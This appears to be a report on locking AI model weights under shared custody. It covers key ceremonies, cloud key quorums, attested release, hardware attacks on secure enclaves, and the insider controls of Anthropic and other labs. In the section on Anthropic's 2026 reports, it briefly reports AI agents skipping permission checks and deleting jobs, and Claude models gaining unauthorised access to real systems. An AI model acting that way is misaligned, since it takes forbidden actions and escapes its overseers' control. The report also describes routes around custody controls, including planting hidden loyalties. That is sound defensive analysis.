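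A new root key was due to take over in October, so the August ceremony produced four sets of signatures, one for going ahead and three in case of delay or reversal. JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026) relays ICANN's announcement that the switch on 11 October went to plan, although ICANN was still assessing reports that it had affected some systems.

Seven other outsiders, the recovery key shareholders, each keep a share of the backup's encryption key, often in a bank deposit box. Any five can rebuild that key, but they cannot recover the root key without IANA, which keeps the encrypted backup in its safes. Once a year each shareholder proves possession, typically by sending a photograph of the share next to a secret phrase that IANA supplies. IANA's *Common Questions on Trusted Community Representatives* says that IANA will plan a new split if more than one share goes missing.

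### How well it would hold against the operator

IANA's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025) puts the chance of finding a group willing to collude at under one in a million, if 5 percent of the trusted people are dishonest. For using an HSM at one site, a plot needs one of two administrators, one of two internal witnesses, one of two controllers for each safe, and three of seven officers. The chance that at least one person in a pair is dishonest is 1 − 0.95², or 0.0975. The chance that at least three officers are dishonest is about 0.0038. Multiplying gives

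0.0975⁴ × 0.0038 ≈ 0.00000034

or about one in three million. But this assumes that people turn dishonest independently of one another. The administrators, witnesses and safe controllers all work for the operator, and a leader could order all of them to help. If they obeyed, only the officers would stand in the way, and the chance would rise to about one in 270.

Even that may be too favourable, because the officers take home only the keys to their deposit boxes. The cards stay in the operator's building with the HSMs, and the PIN is public. Under IANA's procedure, staff force a box open in front of a witness when an officer's key is unavailable. Staff acting on illegitimate orders could force open three boxes. The cameras, bag numbers and audits would make this hard to hide but wouldn't physically prevent it.

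Detecting a compromise is more useful to IANA than it would be to an AI lab, because IANA can replace the root key and each signature is valid for at most 21 days. A lab that discovers its weights were improperly unlocked cannot recall copies already made.

### A lock on use

Nuclear weapons show the difference between guarding an object and locking its use. Under the US two-person rule, nobody may be alone with a weapon, and each of the two people must know enough to recognise when the other is doing something unauthorised. This rule guards the weapon, but it fails if the two people collude or if attackers overrun the site. A permissive action link is a coded lock built into the weapon that prevents arming without the right code. The United States began fitting these locks in the early 1960s, when it worried about who might seize the weapons it kept at allied bases in Europe. Because the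 code is kept elsewhere, capturing the weapon is not enough to use it.

Encryption keeps thieves from using stolen weights, as locks do for stolen nuclear weapons, provided that the cards or shares are not in the same building. But the nuclear system was not designed to restrain the US president, who can order a launch without anyone else's consent. The locks ensure that crews launch only on such an order. A lab that copied this arrangement would be protected from thieves and rogue employees but not from its chief executive.

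### Quorums in cloud services and software vaults

A lab that rents its computers may also prefer to rent its key storage. Several products offer a quorum, but they apply it to different things. Vendors often add features, so the table covers only the general design.

| Product | What a quorum can control | What one privileged person may still do |
|---|---|---|
| AWS KMS, Amazon's standard key service | No customer quorum on ordinary decryption | Change the key's policy to give someone access |
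| AWS CloudHSM, with dedicated devices | Managing users, and some operations on individual keys | Delete the devices through the AWS account |
| Azure Managed HSM | Restoring the HSM's contents after a disaster | Give someone a role that can use the keys |
| Google Cloud's single-tenant HSM | Managing the HSM, including its list of approvers | Allow key use through ordinary account permissions |
| HashiCorp Vault, a software vault | Opening the vault after a restart, or creating an all-powerful "root token" | Read the open vault's memory, or change its rules with a root token |

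In most of these products, the quorum protects setup and recovery, while ordinary permissions determine who can decrypt day-to-day. Whoever controls those permissions can in practice bypass the quorum without breaking any cryptography. CloudHSM comes closest to what the example lab needs, because its users log in to the device itself and owning the AWS account does not let anyone use a key. However, the lab would have to check that its quorum covers unwrapping data keys, and the account owner could still destroy the devices.

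By default, HashiCorp Vault uses Shamir's scheme with five shares and a threshold of three, but the three keyholders are needed only to open the vault. It then stays open and answers requests until someone seals it or the program stops. The paid version can require further approvals for individual requests, though a root token is not bound by the policies that impose them. With any rented service, the custodians must trust the cloud company as well as the HSM maker.

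### The example lab's first ceremony

The lab should hold its first ceremony before training begins, so that a wrapping key exists when the training run saves its first checkpoint. All five keyholders attend. A lab engineer follows the script, and an employee of the audit firm other than the firm's keyholder checks each step.

1. The auditor buys two HSMs and compares their serial numbers and seals with details that the maker sends separately. This makes it harder for the lab to substitute a doctored device.
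2. The engineer starts an offline laptop from a disc whose fingerprint the keyholders have already checked.
3. Before any key exists, the engineer sets the three-of-five rule for unwrapping data keys, exporting backups, changing users and installing firmware. If the device allows it, deleting a key needs four approvals.
4. The first HSM creates the wrapping key. The engineer reads out its fingerprint, and every keyholder writes it down, so that nobody can later present a different key as the original.
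5. The HSM exports an encrypted backup and splits the backup's key into five shares with a threshold of four. Four keyholders use their shares to restore the backup on the second HSM, which will go to another site.
6. Three keyholders unwrap a dummy data key with their cards. The other two repeat the test with one of the first three, so all five cards have worked. Then two try alone, and the HSM must refuse.

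The higher threshold for the backup makes sense because anyone with the backup and enough shares could rebuild the wrapping key without an HSM or a witness. But losing two shares would make the backup useless, so the keyholders should make a new set as soon as one goes missing.

Each keyholder chooses a private PIN and takes their card and share home in separate sealed bags. In the root ceremony, by contrast, the cards stay on site. Cards are easier to steal from homes and offices than from a guarded safe, but a thief would need three of them, their PINs and access to an HSM. The advantage of keeping the cards off site is that the chief executive can't obtain a quorum by ordering staff to open a safe.

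The lab might not want to publish the recording of the key ceremony, because it would show thieves the equipment and the layout of the room. It can give each keyholder a copy and publish only the recording's cryptographic hash, which would reveal any later edit.

Root ceremonies typically take three or four hours, and there are about four a year. The lab could manage that for creating keys, replacing shares and recovering from a disaster, but it couldn't assemble three people every time a server restarts. For everyday operation, the keyholders would have to approve rules in advance that specify which machines, running which software, may receive a data key from the HSM.

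## Running and training a model while its weights stay locked

Shared custody is harder to apply to a running model than to stored files because the processors running the model hold its weights decrypted in memory. A lab can hide the weights from its own administrators by using trusted execution environments, parts of a processor that prevent the machine's operator from seeing the data and code in use.

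### Thousands of readable copies

The Nvidia B200, a recent AI processor, has about 183 gigabytes of usable memory. A server with eight of them has 1.46 terabytes, so the example lab needs two servers for each copy of its 2-terabyte model. If the lab runs 10,000 servers, it keeps about 5,000 decrypted copies in memory around the clock. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) points out that on ordinary servers, anyone who controls the operating system or can physically reach the machine can read the weights.

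Each server needs the data key again whenever it restarts. If 1 percent of the 10,000 servers restart on a given day, the keyholders receive 100 requests, or about one every 14 minutes, day and night. Under a three-of-five rule, these requests require 300 approvals. A software update that restarts the whole fleet would produce 10,000 requests at once. Even if the lab could hire enough people, they would soon be approving requests without reading them.

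The keyholders have to approve a release policy, which lists the hardware and code that can receive a data key from the key system. They meet when the policy changes, perhaps every few weeks, and software checks each server against the list.

### How a server gets the key

The software needs reliable evidence of what a server is running, but an administrator could fake anything the server's ordinary software reports. Attestation provides better evidence because the processor signs a statement about the device and the code it has loaded, using a key that the administrator should not be able to reach.

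The idea of using attestation to lock model weights is several years old. The Future of Life Institute's *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (2023) describes a prototype in which an AI custodian leased a model to a borrower it didn't trust. The model ran on the borrower's machine, but the custodian kept an off-switch and the borrower could not read the weights. The prototype used ordinary Intel processors, which were too slow for practical use.

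In September 2026 OPAQUE, a company that sells confidential computing (the industry's name for work inside trusted execution environments), released a more developed design called the Weight Custody Manifest. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* describes it as a developer preview, meant for AI companies whose customers want to run a model on their own machines. The release works as follows:

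1. The model's builder encrypts the weights. The builder and a custodian both sign a manifest, a file that identifies the weights and lists the software allowed to run them.
2. A server loads the serving software into a trusted execution environment. The hardware computes a measurement, which is a fingerprint of that software.
3. The server contacts a key broker, the program that releases data keys. The broker replies with a random challenge that works only once, so nobody can reuse an old attestation.
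4. The server creates a temporary pair of keys, one public and one private. The processor signs an attestation containing the challenge, the measurement and the public key. If the policy requires a particular GPU (the type of processor that does most of a model's arithmetic), the GPU supplies evidence too.
5. The broker checks that the signatures trace back to the chip makers, that nobody has revoked the certificates, that the challenge is fresh and that the measurement is on the manifest's list.
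6. If every check passes, the broker encrypts the data key with the server's public key. Only software inside that trusted execution environment has the private key, so only it can recover the data key and decrypt the weights.

Imran Siddique, OPAQUE's chief platform officer, demonstrates the fifth step in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* by requesting the same key twice. The first request includes the approved measurement, and the broker releases the key. The second includes the measurement of a modified serving program, and the broker rejects it because that measurement isn't on the approved list.

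The server must also renew its permission within a set period. If it doesn't, it must stop serving and wipe the key. The custodian can therefore shut the server down by refusing renewal, although Siddique cautions that a Python program's record that it has stopped does not prove that the memory is clean.

A matching measurement means only that the server loaded the expected program. If that program can export weights, it can still do so inside the trusted execution environment. Somebody therefore has to read the program's source code before the keyholders approve the measurement. The keyholders also need to know that the measured program was built from that source code, which they can check if independent builds produce identical files. OPAQUE reports that two builds of its toolkit matched across 5,948 files.

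The public test suite has 91 tests, all of which pass. They cover the manifest's signatures, the decision to release a key, custody while the model runs, and lineage (the record of which models derive from which). But they test the protocol's logic with invented certificates and don't check GPU signatures. The public demonstration runs the broker and the server in one ordinary program with a placeholder key. According to Help Net Security, OPAQUE says it has also run the exchange on an Nvidia H100 and on AMD and Intel servers in commercial clouds. Because this is the company's own account, a lab would need to repeat the test on its own hardware and have outsiders review it.

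### Putting the keyholders behind the broker

The example lab would replace the manifest's two signatures with signatures from any three of its five keyholders. It would then have to protect the broker. If the broker can have the HSM unwrap any data key, an administrator who controls the broker can skip the attestation and request the key directly. The administrator might also point the broker to a different manifest. Siddique notes that valid signatures are not enough, because the broker must also be configured beforehand to trust a particular manifest.

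One solution is to build the broker's checks into the HSM, if the device can run custom code, and to require a quorum to change that code. Another is to give each keyholder a broker and a share of the wrapping key. A restarting server would send its attestation to all five brokers. Each would check it separately and return a partial result for threshold decryption, encrypted so that only the server could read it. The server would combine any three results to recover the data key. An administrator would have to subvert three brokers in three organisations, and the data key would never exist in readable form outside an approved server.

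Under the second arrangement, the lab's daily operations depend on the keyholders' machines. If three brokers fail, no server can restart, and if 1 percent of servers need a restart each day, the lab loses about 7 percent of its fleet in a week. Short renewal periods make an outage worse. With a 24-hour limit, three keyholders could shut down the whole service within a day, but so could a day-long fault in their brokers. The lab would need spare brokers under each keyholder's control.

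A good release policy can limit both who copies the weights and how the chief executive uses them. Suppose the only approved program records every request and runs the lab's usual safety filters. To run the model secretly, the chief executive would need a program without those features, but that program would have a different measurement and so would not receive the key. The chief executive could still use the approved service for a harmful purpose, but it would record the requests. The policy would have to require the program to send those records to someone outside the company, because otherwise the chief executive could order staff to delete them.

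### What the protection costs in speed

Encryption slows down communication between chips much more than it slows down arithmetic. Asad and Grunseid ran the same models on the same B200 server with protection on and off. Sending a command from the main processor to a GPU took about 3.5 microseconds without protection and almost 16 with it. One common serving program sent about 185 commands for each step of text generation, so protection added 2.3 milliseconds to a step that had taken 4.5.

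Engineers can avoid most of the slowdown from protection by bundling commands. In a synthetic test, protection made each step take 2.41 times as long when the processor sent 181 commands separately, but only 1.04 times as long when it sent them as one bundle. Multiple GPUs also have to encrypt the data they exchange. Software cannot remove that delay, but engineers can reduce it by dividing the model so that less data moves.

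| Workload on B200 GPUs | Measured cost of protection |
|---|---|
| One GPU, patched serving software | Under 1% of output |
| One GPU, standard serving software | 34–39% of output |
| Four GPUs, a 229-billion-weight model | About 1.5% of output |
| Eight GPUs, same model | About 3% of output |
| Eight GPUs, same model, short answers | About 14% of output |
| Eight GPUs, training | Steps take 10–13% longer |

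Both authors work at Confidential.ai and may have a commercial interest in low figures. Their study also assumes the hardware is secure and measures only the performance loss. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found larger losses on a single previous-generation GPU, 17.7 percent for one model and 21.1 percent for another. The example lab should expect its loss to depend heavily on how well its engineers tune the software. It would need about 310 more servers to make up for a 3 percent loss across 10,000 servers, and 2,500 more to make up for a 20 percent loss.

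These figures all come from single servers, but the lab's model doesn't fit in one. Protection on this hardware blocks GPUs from sending data directly to the network, so traffic between servers must pass through the main processors over a slower encrypted path. Asad and Grunseid did not measure this delay. The lab could avoid the problem by compressing the weights to one byte each, which would shrink the model to 1 terabyte and let it fit in one server.

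Loading also takes longer. In one test, data transferred into a protected GPU at 3.5 gigabytes per second, compared with 51.6 without protection. At the protected rate, sixteen GPUs loading in parallel would need about 36 seconds to load the uncompressed model, instead of two to three. This delay occurs only at a restart, so it hardly matters for a server that then runs for weeks.

### Attacks on the hardware

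Attested release depends on the secret key with which a processor signs its attestations. Somebody who extracts that key can falsely attest that approved software is running in a protected environment, and a broker that accepts the attestation will send them the data key. Help Net Security notes that a valid signature cannot show whether the signing key is still safely in the chip.

In 2025 researchers showed that extracting such keys was cheap. Three attacks, WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, each required attaching a small device between a server's processor and its memory. Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham built the Battering RAM device for under 50 euros and used it to take sensitive data from protected Intel and AMD systems. They warned that someone with brief access to the motherboard, such as a data centre maintenance worker, could carry out the attack without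 leaving a trace.

WireTap and Battering RAM worked only on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory. TEE.fail extended the threat to the newer DDR5 (SecurityWeek, *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD*). Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) report in *TEE.fail* that their attack needed physical access to the server, control of its operating system, and equipment costing under $1,000. They extracted an attestation key from an Intel machine that Intel's own system rated as fully up to date, then passed Nvidia's GPU attestation while running the work with no protection. Intel has indicated that it cannot fix the weakness in existing processors by updating their internal code.

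Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position that its protection does not cover physical attacks of this kind. AMD takes the same view. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, replies that physical access is exactly what these environments are supposed to protect against. Intel's position is reasonable for a customer who trusts a cloud company's guards and mainly fears hackers or other customers, but it doesn't help a keyholder whose potential adversary owns the building. At the example lab, the chief executive's staff install the memory and administer the operating system, so two of them could have all the access the TEE.fail attack requires.

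Newer hardware has not solved this. In September 2026, *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues) presented an attack that can forge attestations on Intel's current technology, using a device that someone can install in minutes. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that the device costs under $200, that the attacker also needs software control of the server, and that no simple software patch is possible.

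Some attacks don't need physical access. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* reports that researchers at ETH Zurich found a way for a malicious server operator to read protected memory and forge AMD attestations using software alone. AMD released firmware updates. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes another software attack, which extracted a root secret from an older generation of AMD server processors. A release policy has to name a minimum firmware version and exclude chips with flaws that an update can't fix, and someone has to revise it quickly when researchers find a new flaw.

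Attackers might also redirect the connection instead of attacking the hardware. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, which found that a client relying on attestation can check a legitimate server and still encrypt its data to a compromised one. The researchers tested seven methods of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. OPAQUE's design encrypts the data key to a public key inside the attestation, so someone who only relays the attestation should be unable to decrypt the data key. Its public example doesn't exercise this step, so the step is a good candidate for outside review.

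The best available defence against physical attacks is to control which machines may receive a key and who can touch them. Chuang and colleagues suggest listing individual processors known to be in secure places, so that a forged statement from any other processor fails. *TEE Anchor* (2026) similarly proposes that an organisation vouch for particular machines, since attackers have to install their device on the machine itself, which is harder in a guarded data centre.

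At the example lab, an organisation other than the lab should vouch for the servers. The auditor could record each processor's identity, seal the cases and keep its own cameras in the server rooms. At ten minutes a server, one inspector would need about 42 working weeks to seal 10,000 servers, so the auditor would need a small team and would have to return whenever staff replaced a part. These measures make physical tampering slower and more visible, much as the bags and cameras do at a root key ceremony.

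### Computing without decrypting anything

Cryptography can remove the need to trust the hardware. In secure multi-party computation, several parties hold shares of the weights and run the model together without anyone assembling the full weights. In homomorphic encryption, one computer calculates directly on encrypted numbers and produces an encrypted answer, which the keyholders decrypt jointly.

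The earlier three-of-five example shows how calculating on shares works. The secret was 11, in arithmetic modulo 17, and the five shares were 1, 14, 16, 7 and 4. Suppose 11 is now one weight of a model, and a user's input requires multiplying it by 2. Each keyholder doubles their own share. The head of security, the director and the auditor get 2, 11 and 14. Combining these with the same interpolation weights as before gives

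14 × 2 + 15 × 11 + 6 × 14 = 277

which leaves a remainder of 5. That is correct, because 2 × 11 = 22, which also leaves 5. The keyholders computed the product without reconstructing the weight.

The next layer of the model is harder to compute. Its inputs are the results of the first layer, which have to stay secret because they could reveal the weights, so the keyholders must now multiply one shared number by another. If each keyholder multiplies their two shares, the results lie on a curve of degree four instead of two. Determining that curve takes five points, so recovering the result would take all five keyholders instead of three. To return to a threshold of three, they have to exchange messages and create new shares after each round of multiplications. A language model has dozens of layers, and also uses functions such as exponentials that need many more rounds.

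Published speeds have improved quickly but started very low. In 2023 a three-party system called PUMA took about five minutes to produce one token, a word or part of a word, from a model with 7 billion weights. In 2024 SIGMA, a two-party system that ran on GPUs, ran a 13-billion-weight model in about 44 seconds, although it relied on a trusted dealer to prepare random numbers in advance. New two-server designs were still being compared with SIGMA in 2026. If SIGMA's time grew in proportion to the number of weights, the example lab's model would take about 56 minutes per token. Even if it ran a hundred times faster, each token would take 34 seconds, and a page of a thousand tokens would take about nine and a half hours.

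Storage would grow too. Systems of this kind often store shares as eight-byte numbers. Each of the five keyholders would then hold 8 terabytes and need enough processors to work on all of it.

Homomorphic encryption needs less communication but much more arithmetic. Small errors build up as the computer works on encrypted numbers, and it must regularly run a slow procedure to remove them. Much of the research on both methods protects users' questions from the company running the model, rather than protecting the weights, which that company can read or which are already public. Hiding the weights as well adds to the overhead.

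Computing on shares would let any three of the five keyholders stop the model by refusing to take part, and nobody could continue with a stolen data key. Attested release cannot give keyholders that power. For now, a lab might use this method for a small but sensitive model or a short test on a compressed one, but it is far too slow for a frontier model with paying customers.

### Training and research

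Locking new checkpoints is easier than unlocking old ones, because only unlocking requires a quorum of keyholders. With a public-key system such as ElGamal, the training program can create a new data key for each checkpoint and wrap it with the keyholders' public key. A 90-day training run that saves its weights hourly would produce 2,160 checkpoints, and the program could lock them all without involving the keyholders.

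A custody scheme has to allow for restarts. When a machine fails during a large run, the training program stops and reloads the last checkpoint. This has to happen within minutes because thousands of expensive processors sit idle in the meantime. The release policy can include the training program's measurement and let the brokers release the latest checkpoint to that program automatically. Releasing older checkpoints, which restarts rarely need, can require a quorum.

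The unencrypted weights in the training machines' memory are a bigger problem. The 10 to 13 percent slowdown that Asad and Grunseid measured would extend a 90-day run to about 100 days. They trained models of about 41 and 43 billion weights on a single server, and one training method that uses eight-bit numbers took 24 percent longer. A frontier run uses thousands of servers that constantly exchange data. With direct transfers from GPU to network blocked, that data has to take an encrypted path at about 10 gigabytes a second per GPU, while a network card rated at 400 gigabits per second could carry 50 gigabytes. The slowdown on a frontier run could therefore be much greater than 13 percent, and the lab would have to measure it on a small cluster before committing itself. A newer standard called TDISP would let GPUs and network cards communicate directly inside the protected environment, but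 the hardware and drivers in the B200 study did not yet support it.

Researchers keep changing the code, and every change produces a new measurement that the keyholders must approve. If a hundred researchers each test two changes a day, the keyholders face 200 approvals, each for unfamiliar code and twice as many as the server restarts would have generated. Protection also disables some of the tools researchers use to find out why a program is slow, because detailed timing information could leak secrets.

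The lab could have the keyholders approve an outer program that rarely changes. This program would receive the data key, load the weights and run the researchers' code in a sealed compartment with no network connection and a limit on outgoing data. Researchers could then change their experiments without a new approval. Most early experiments could use small models that need no lock.

The compartment makes it hard to carry the weights away, but it doesn't stop anyone from altering them. A researcher acting on the chief executive's orders could train a hidden loyalty into the model with code that never tries to export anything. Approving each experiment would not reliably prevent this, because the harmful part might be a few thousand examples in a very large training set. A more practical check is for the outer program to sign a record of the starting checkpoint, code, training data and resulting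 checkpoint. Before a checkpoint goes into service, three keyholders would have to approve it, and the auditor could use the record to decide what to examine. This gives the auditor time to examine the checkpoint thoroughly, though nobody can yet guarantee that this would reveal a well-hidden loyalty.

### What the example lab could lock today

| Stage | Can the lab use shared custody now? | Main cost |
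|---|---|---|
| Stored checkpoints | Yes | Key ceremonies and backups |
| Serving from one machine | Yes, if outsiders inspect the hardware | About 1–3% of output when well tuned, far more when not |
| Serving across several machines | Probably | No published measurement |
| Small training jobs on one machine | Yes, for copying | 10–13% more time, or 24% with some methods |
| Research on full-size weights | Partly, inside a sealed compartment | Slower work and fewer tools |
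| A full frontier training run | Checkpoints, yes; memory, only experimentally | Unknown, possibly well above 13% |
| Running on shares or encrypted weights | Only for small models | Seconds to minutes per token |

The lab would do well to begin with checkpoints, because the training program can encrypt each one in memory before writing it to disk, and this doesn't require better GPUs. The lab could then move its serving fleet to attested release, starting with the models it considers most dangerous. Until it can also protect the memory of its training machines, an administrator of those machines could copy a new model before the keyholders are asked to approve anything. For those machines, the lab would have to rely on ordinary measures, such as requiring a second engineer to approve access and strictly limiting what can leave the network.

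## What AI companies do now

At least two frontier developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, require a second person's approval for some access to model weights and restrict what data can leave the networks that hold them. These controls make theft harder but do less to restrain a chief executive, because both the person asking for access and the person approving it usually work for that executive.

### Anthropic's measures of May 2025

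Anthropic sorts its protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). These are separate from RAND's security levels, so ASL-3 does not mean SL3. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 as its first model under ASL-3, because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training make biological or similar weapons.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes several of more than 100 new security controls, including two-party control of access to the weights. An employee who needs access must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's authorization at the time of the request. The access expires automatically. Anthropic presented this in its October 2024 plans, which are still on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026), as a way to remove standing access to the weights, so that a thief who hijacks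 one engineer's account cannot simply open them.

An approval rule, unlike a split key, fails if somebody tampers with the program that enforces it, so Anthropic also controls changes to its security code. Programmers must sign their changes cryptographically, some changes need extra reviews, and named teams are responsible for the most critical parts. Claude helps review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files.

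Another control, allowlisting, lets employees' computers run only software on an approved list. If an engineer opens an infected attachment, the malware should not run. Anthropic claims only that allowlisting and its detection software block less sophisticated malware. An attacker who hid malicious code inside an approved program could still get it to run.

### How a limit on outgoing data works

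Anthropic limits how fast data can leave the closed part of its network where the weights are stored. This part has few exits, and equipment at each one restricts how many bytes can leave per second. Because the weights are so large, a low enough limit makes copying them out very slow. Anthropic considers this limit more experimental than the other controls.

At the example lab, an ordinary fast connection of 10 gigabits per second could carry the 2-terabyte model away in about 27 minutes. If the lab limited all outgoing traffic to 1 megabyte per second, the same copy would take

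2,000,000 megabytes ÷ 1 megabyte per second = 2,000,000 seconds, or about 23 days

A version compressed to four bits per weight would still take almost six days to copy out. The delay gives the lab's staff time to notice an unusual flow of data and block it. But the limit has to apply to the total traffic through all exits. If the lab had ten exits and allowed 1 megabyte per second through each, a thief using all of them could copy even the uncompressed weights in only 2.3 days.

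The lab also has to send answers to customers. At roughly four bytes per token, 1 megabyte per second carries 250,000 tokens, or 50 per second for each of the lab's 5,000 running copies, which is too little for a busy service. If the lab raised the total to 100 megabytes per second, a thief who could use the whole allowance would have the model in under six hours, perhaps by disguising pieces of it as answers. The lab can prevent this by dividing the allowance among its 10,000 servers. Each could then send 10 kilobytes per second, and a thief who controlled a single server would need more than six years. A thief who controlled a hundred servers would again need 23 days.

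In 2025 Anthropic called its limits on outbound data preliminary, and it has not published the rate. It expected eventually to lower the rate enough that even an attacker deep inside its systems would struggle to remove the weights before someone noticed. Such a limit doesn't stop somebody from carrying out a disk, and it barely delays the theft of a 32-byte data key. The lab will also need exceptions, for example to send the model to a new data centre, and a chief executive who can order an exception doesn't need to defeat the limit. Anthropic listed reducing exceptions and bypasses among its next steps.

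### The insiders outside Anthropic's scope

Anthropic designed ASL-3 to stop hacktivists, criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and ordinary employees, as well as state programmes that attack many targets without singling out Anthropic. It excluded states that target the company specifically and about ten other groups with comparable resources, reasoning that the model would not add much to their ability to do harm. That reasoning hardly applies to a company leader, who might seek power in ways unrelated to biological weapons.

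Anthropic changed its policy's treatment of insiders the same month it activated ASL-3. Earlier versions explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May 2025, excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic described this as a minor revision to a footnote.

In this footnote, "sophisticated" refers to a person's access, not their skill. Anthropic defines a basic insider as one with no access to systems that process model weights, and a sophisticated insider as one who has persistent access to them or can request temporary access. Anyone who can request access through two-party control is therefore a sophisticated insider. The control hinders these insiders, but Anthropic doesn't claim that ASL-3 as a whole would stop them. It does claim that the control makes an attacker who compromises one account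 less likely to reach the weights. A chief executive who can request access is also outside the scope of ASL-3.

Critics objected that many people have access to "systems that process model weights". On their reading, the exclusion covers hundreds of people with the opportunity and motive to take the weights, including data centre staff outside Anthropic whose interests conflict with the company's. Others took the phrase to mean people with authorized access to the weights themselves, or thought that a cloud company's staff were vendors rather than insiders.

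Anthropic says its partners at outside data centres must have equivalent security, including protections against insiders and approval controls for access. It also committed to improving its defences against insiders as it prepared for higher levels. Cloud staff therefore face some controls, but this doesn't settle the critics' main question of whether Anthropic expects those controls to stop a well-placed person. The published definition supports the broader reading because it mentions access to systems, not permission to open the weights.

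### The policy in 2026

Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026 and has revised it several times since. The version that took effect on 8 July 2026 separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Explicit controls on a chief executive appear only among the recommendations.

Once AI can automate AI research, a developer should be able to argue convincingly that even malicious insiders with the most access would get little help in causing a catastrophe. Anthropic would consider the automation threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation had plausibly helped to double the pace of AI progress. The developer would probably need controls on employees "up to and including the company's CEO", and would have to consider unauthorized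 changes to models as well as theft. The insider threat here is close to the one from leaders that Davidson and his co-authors described.

Anthropic says it cannot commit to these recommendations alone, with a limited exception. If it had clear evidence that no competitor would soon match its most capable model, it would delay development as needed until it had a strong argument for safety along these lines, but only while it believed it had a significant lead. In its October 2026 roadmap, Anthropic considers it plausible that its systems could automate research on this scale as soon as early 2027, so the question of controls on executives may arise within months.

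The company's plan relies more on monitoring insiders than on restricting their access. It aims to keep central records of all critical AI development by 1 January 2027, and to have AI search them for worrying behaviour by people or AI systems. These records could expose a leader who secretly retrained a model, if the monitoring covered the leader and someone willing to act saw the results.

An incident in Anthropic's newest Risk Report, published in August 2026, shows how exemptions weaken monitoring. According to a commentary titled *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an employee whose AI use Anthropic did not log gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start other agents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Staff found out because the jobs had disappeared.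 Anthropic believes this was a mistake but has no monitoring record to confirm it. It has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the checks, but its monitoring still doesn't cover every employee. An executive who wanted to avoid oversight could ask for the same exemption.

### What outsiders can check

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) lists ten notable controls on the weights. Besides those from 2025, they include hourly re-authentication for privileged cloud accounts and a rule that rejects sensitive operations from unapproved network locations, even with valid credentials. Only the requirement for a second employee's approval carried a note that Anthropic had removed some content for public safety. By August, according to the commentary, Anthropic had redacted caveats on six of the ten controls without identifying the six. Anthropic has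 good reason not to tell thieves where the gaps are, but the public cannot judge how well the approval rule works without the missing details.

Both reports leave sophisticated insiders and the most capable states out of scope. In August, Anthropic said that no frontier developer, including itself, could defend against them. It also expects the incentive to steal weights to grow as companies make it harder to misuse or copy models through their public services.

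Anthropic's governance rules let some people outside management see its risk assessments. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the company's scaling policy, approve each Risk Report and then share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees. The board and the trust don't have to explicitly approve a report unless the case for going ahead depends heavily on other companies' models also being dangerous. The trust can also request an outside review. None of these rules requires a trustee or reviewer to approve individual requests to access the weights.

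### Changes since the summer of 2026

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses incidents that the company and the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed in July and August. In three of them, Claude models running without their usual cyber safeguards gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. An outside organization's misconfigured test environment had let the models reach the internet. In the institute's test, staff deliberately gave a model internet access, and it took unauthorized actions. Anthropic was still analysing these incidents at the end of August.

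None of these was a theft of weights, but the misconfigured environment shows a risk for any custody scheme that depends on isolation, because the barrier failed at an organization Anthropic did not run. The example lab would need to test its limits on outgoing data regularly at every site, including its cloud providers' sites.

Anthropic has also changed its mind about fully isolated networks. In May 2026 it doubted that they were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototype environments to measure how much isolation would slow its work, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It had put little effort into the physical security that such environments would need. The same update added goals for the physical security of data centres, because the company is building more of its own. Physical access matters a great deal for trusted execution environments,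 as the cheap attacks on their hardware showed. In February, according to its *Previous goals*, Anthropic listed a study of using that technology throughout model development as a possible project, but it launched two other projects in April.

One of the chosen projects produced a prototype that checks whether a model's output came from a particular set of weights. The check should reveal whether someone secretly replaced an approved model with an altered one, but it could not reveal a hidden loyalty that was already in the weights when the company approved them.

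### Other companies and the new standards

Other developers' public statements give fewer details about who approves access. In June 2024 OpenAI said that several people had to approve access to storage containing its sensitive research weights, and that its research network could send data only to approved internet addresses, whereas Anthropic limits how fast data can leave. Google DeepMind's safety framework recommends security based on RAND's levels, with higher levels for more dangerous capabilities. In frameworks from 2025, Meta said it would let only small groups of staff access models it considered too dangerous to release, and xAI said it aimed to stop motivated thieves without state backing. None of these companies gave an outsider a veto over access in these statements, though they may have tightened their controls since.

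The standards that AI companies might adopt are becoming more detailed. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (August 2026) turns one of the security levels from 2024 into 262 controls. They address 31 of the more feasible routes of attack by organized criminals and insiders, and RAND designed them so that a company could phase them in over six to twelve months. Anthropic's ASL-3 has a similar name, but much of what it leaves out of scope consists of the insider threats that SL3 is meant to address.

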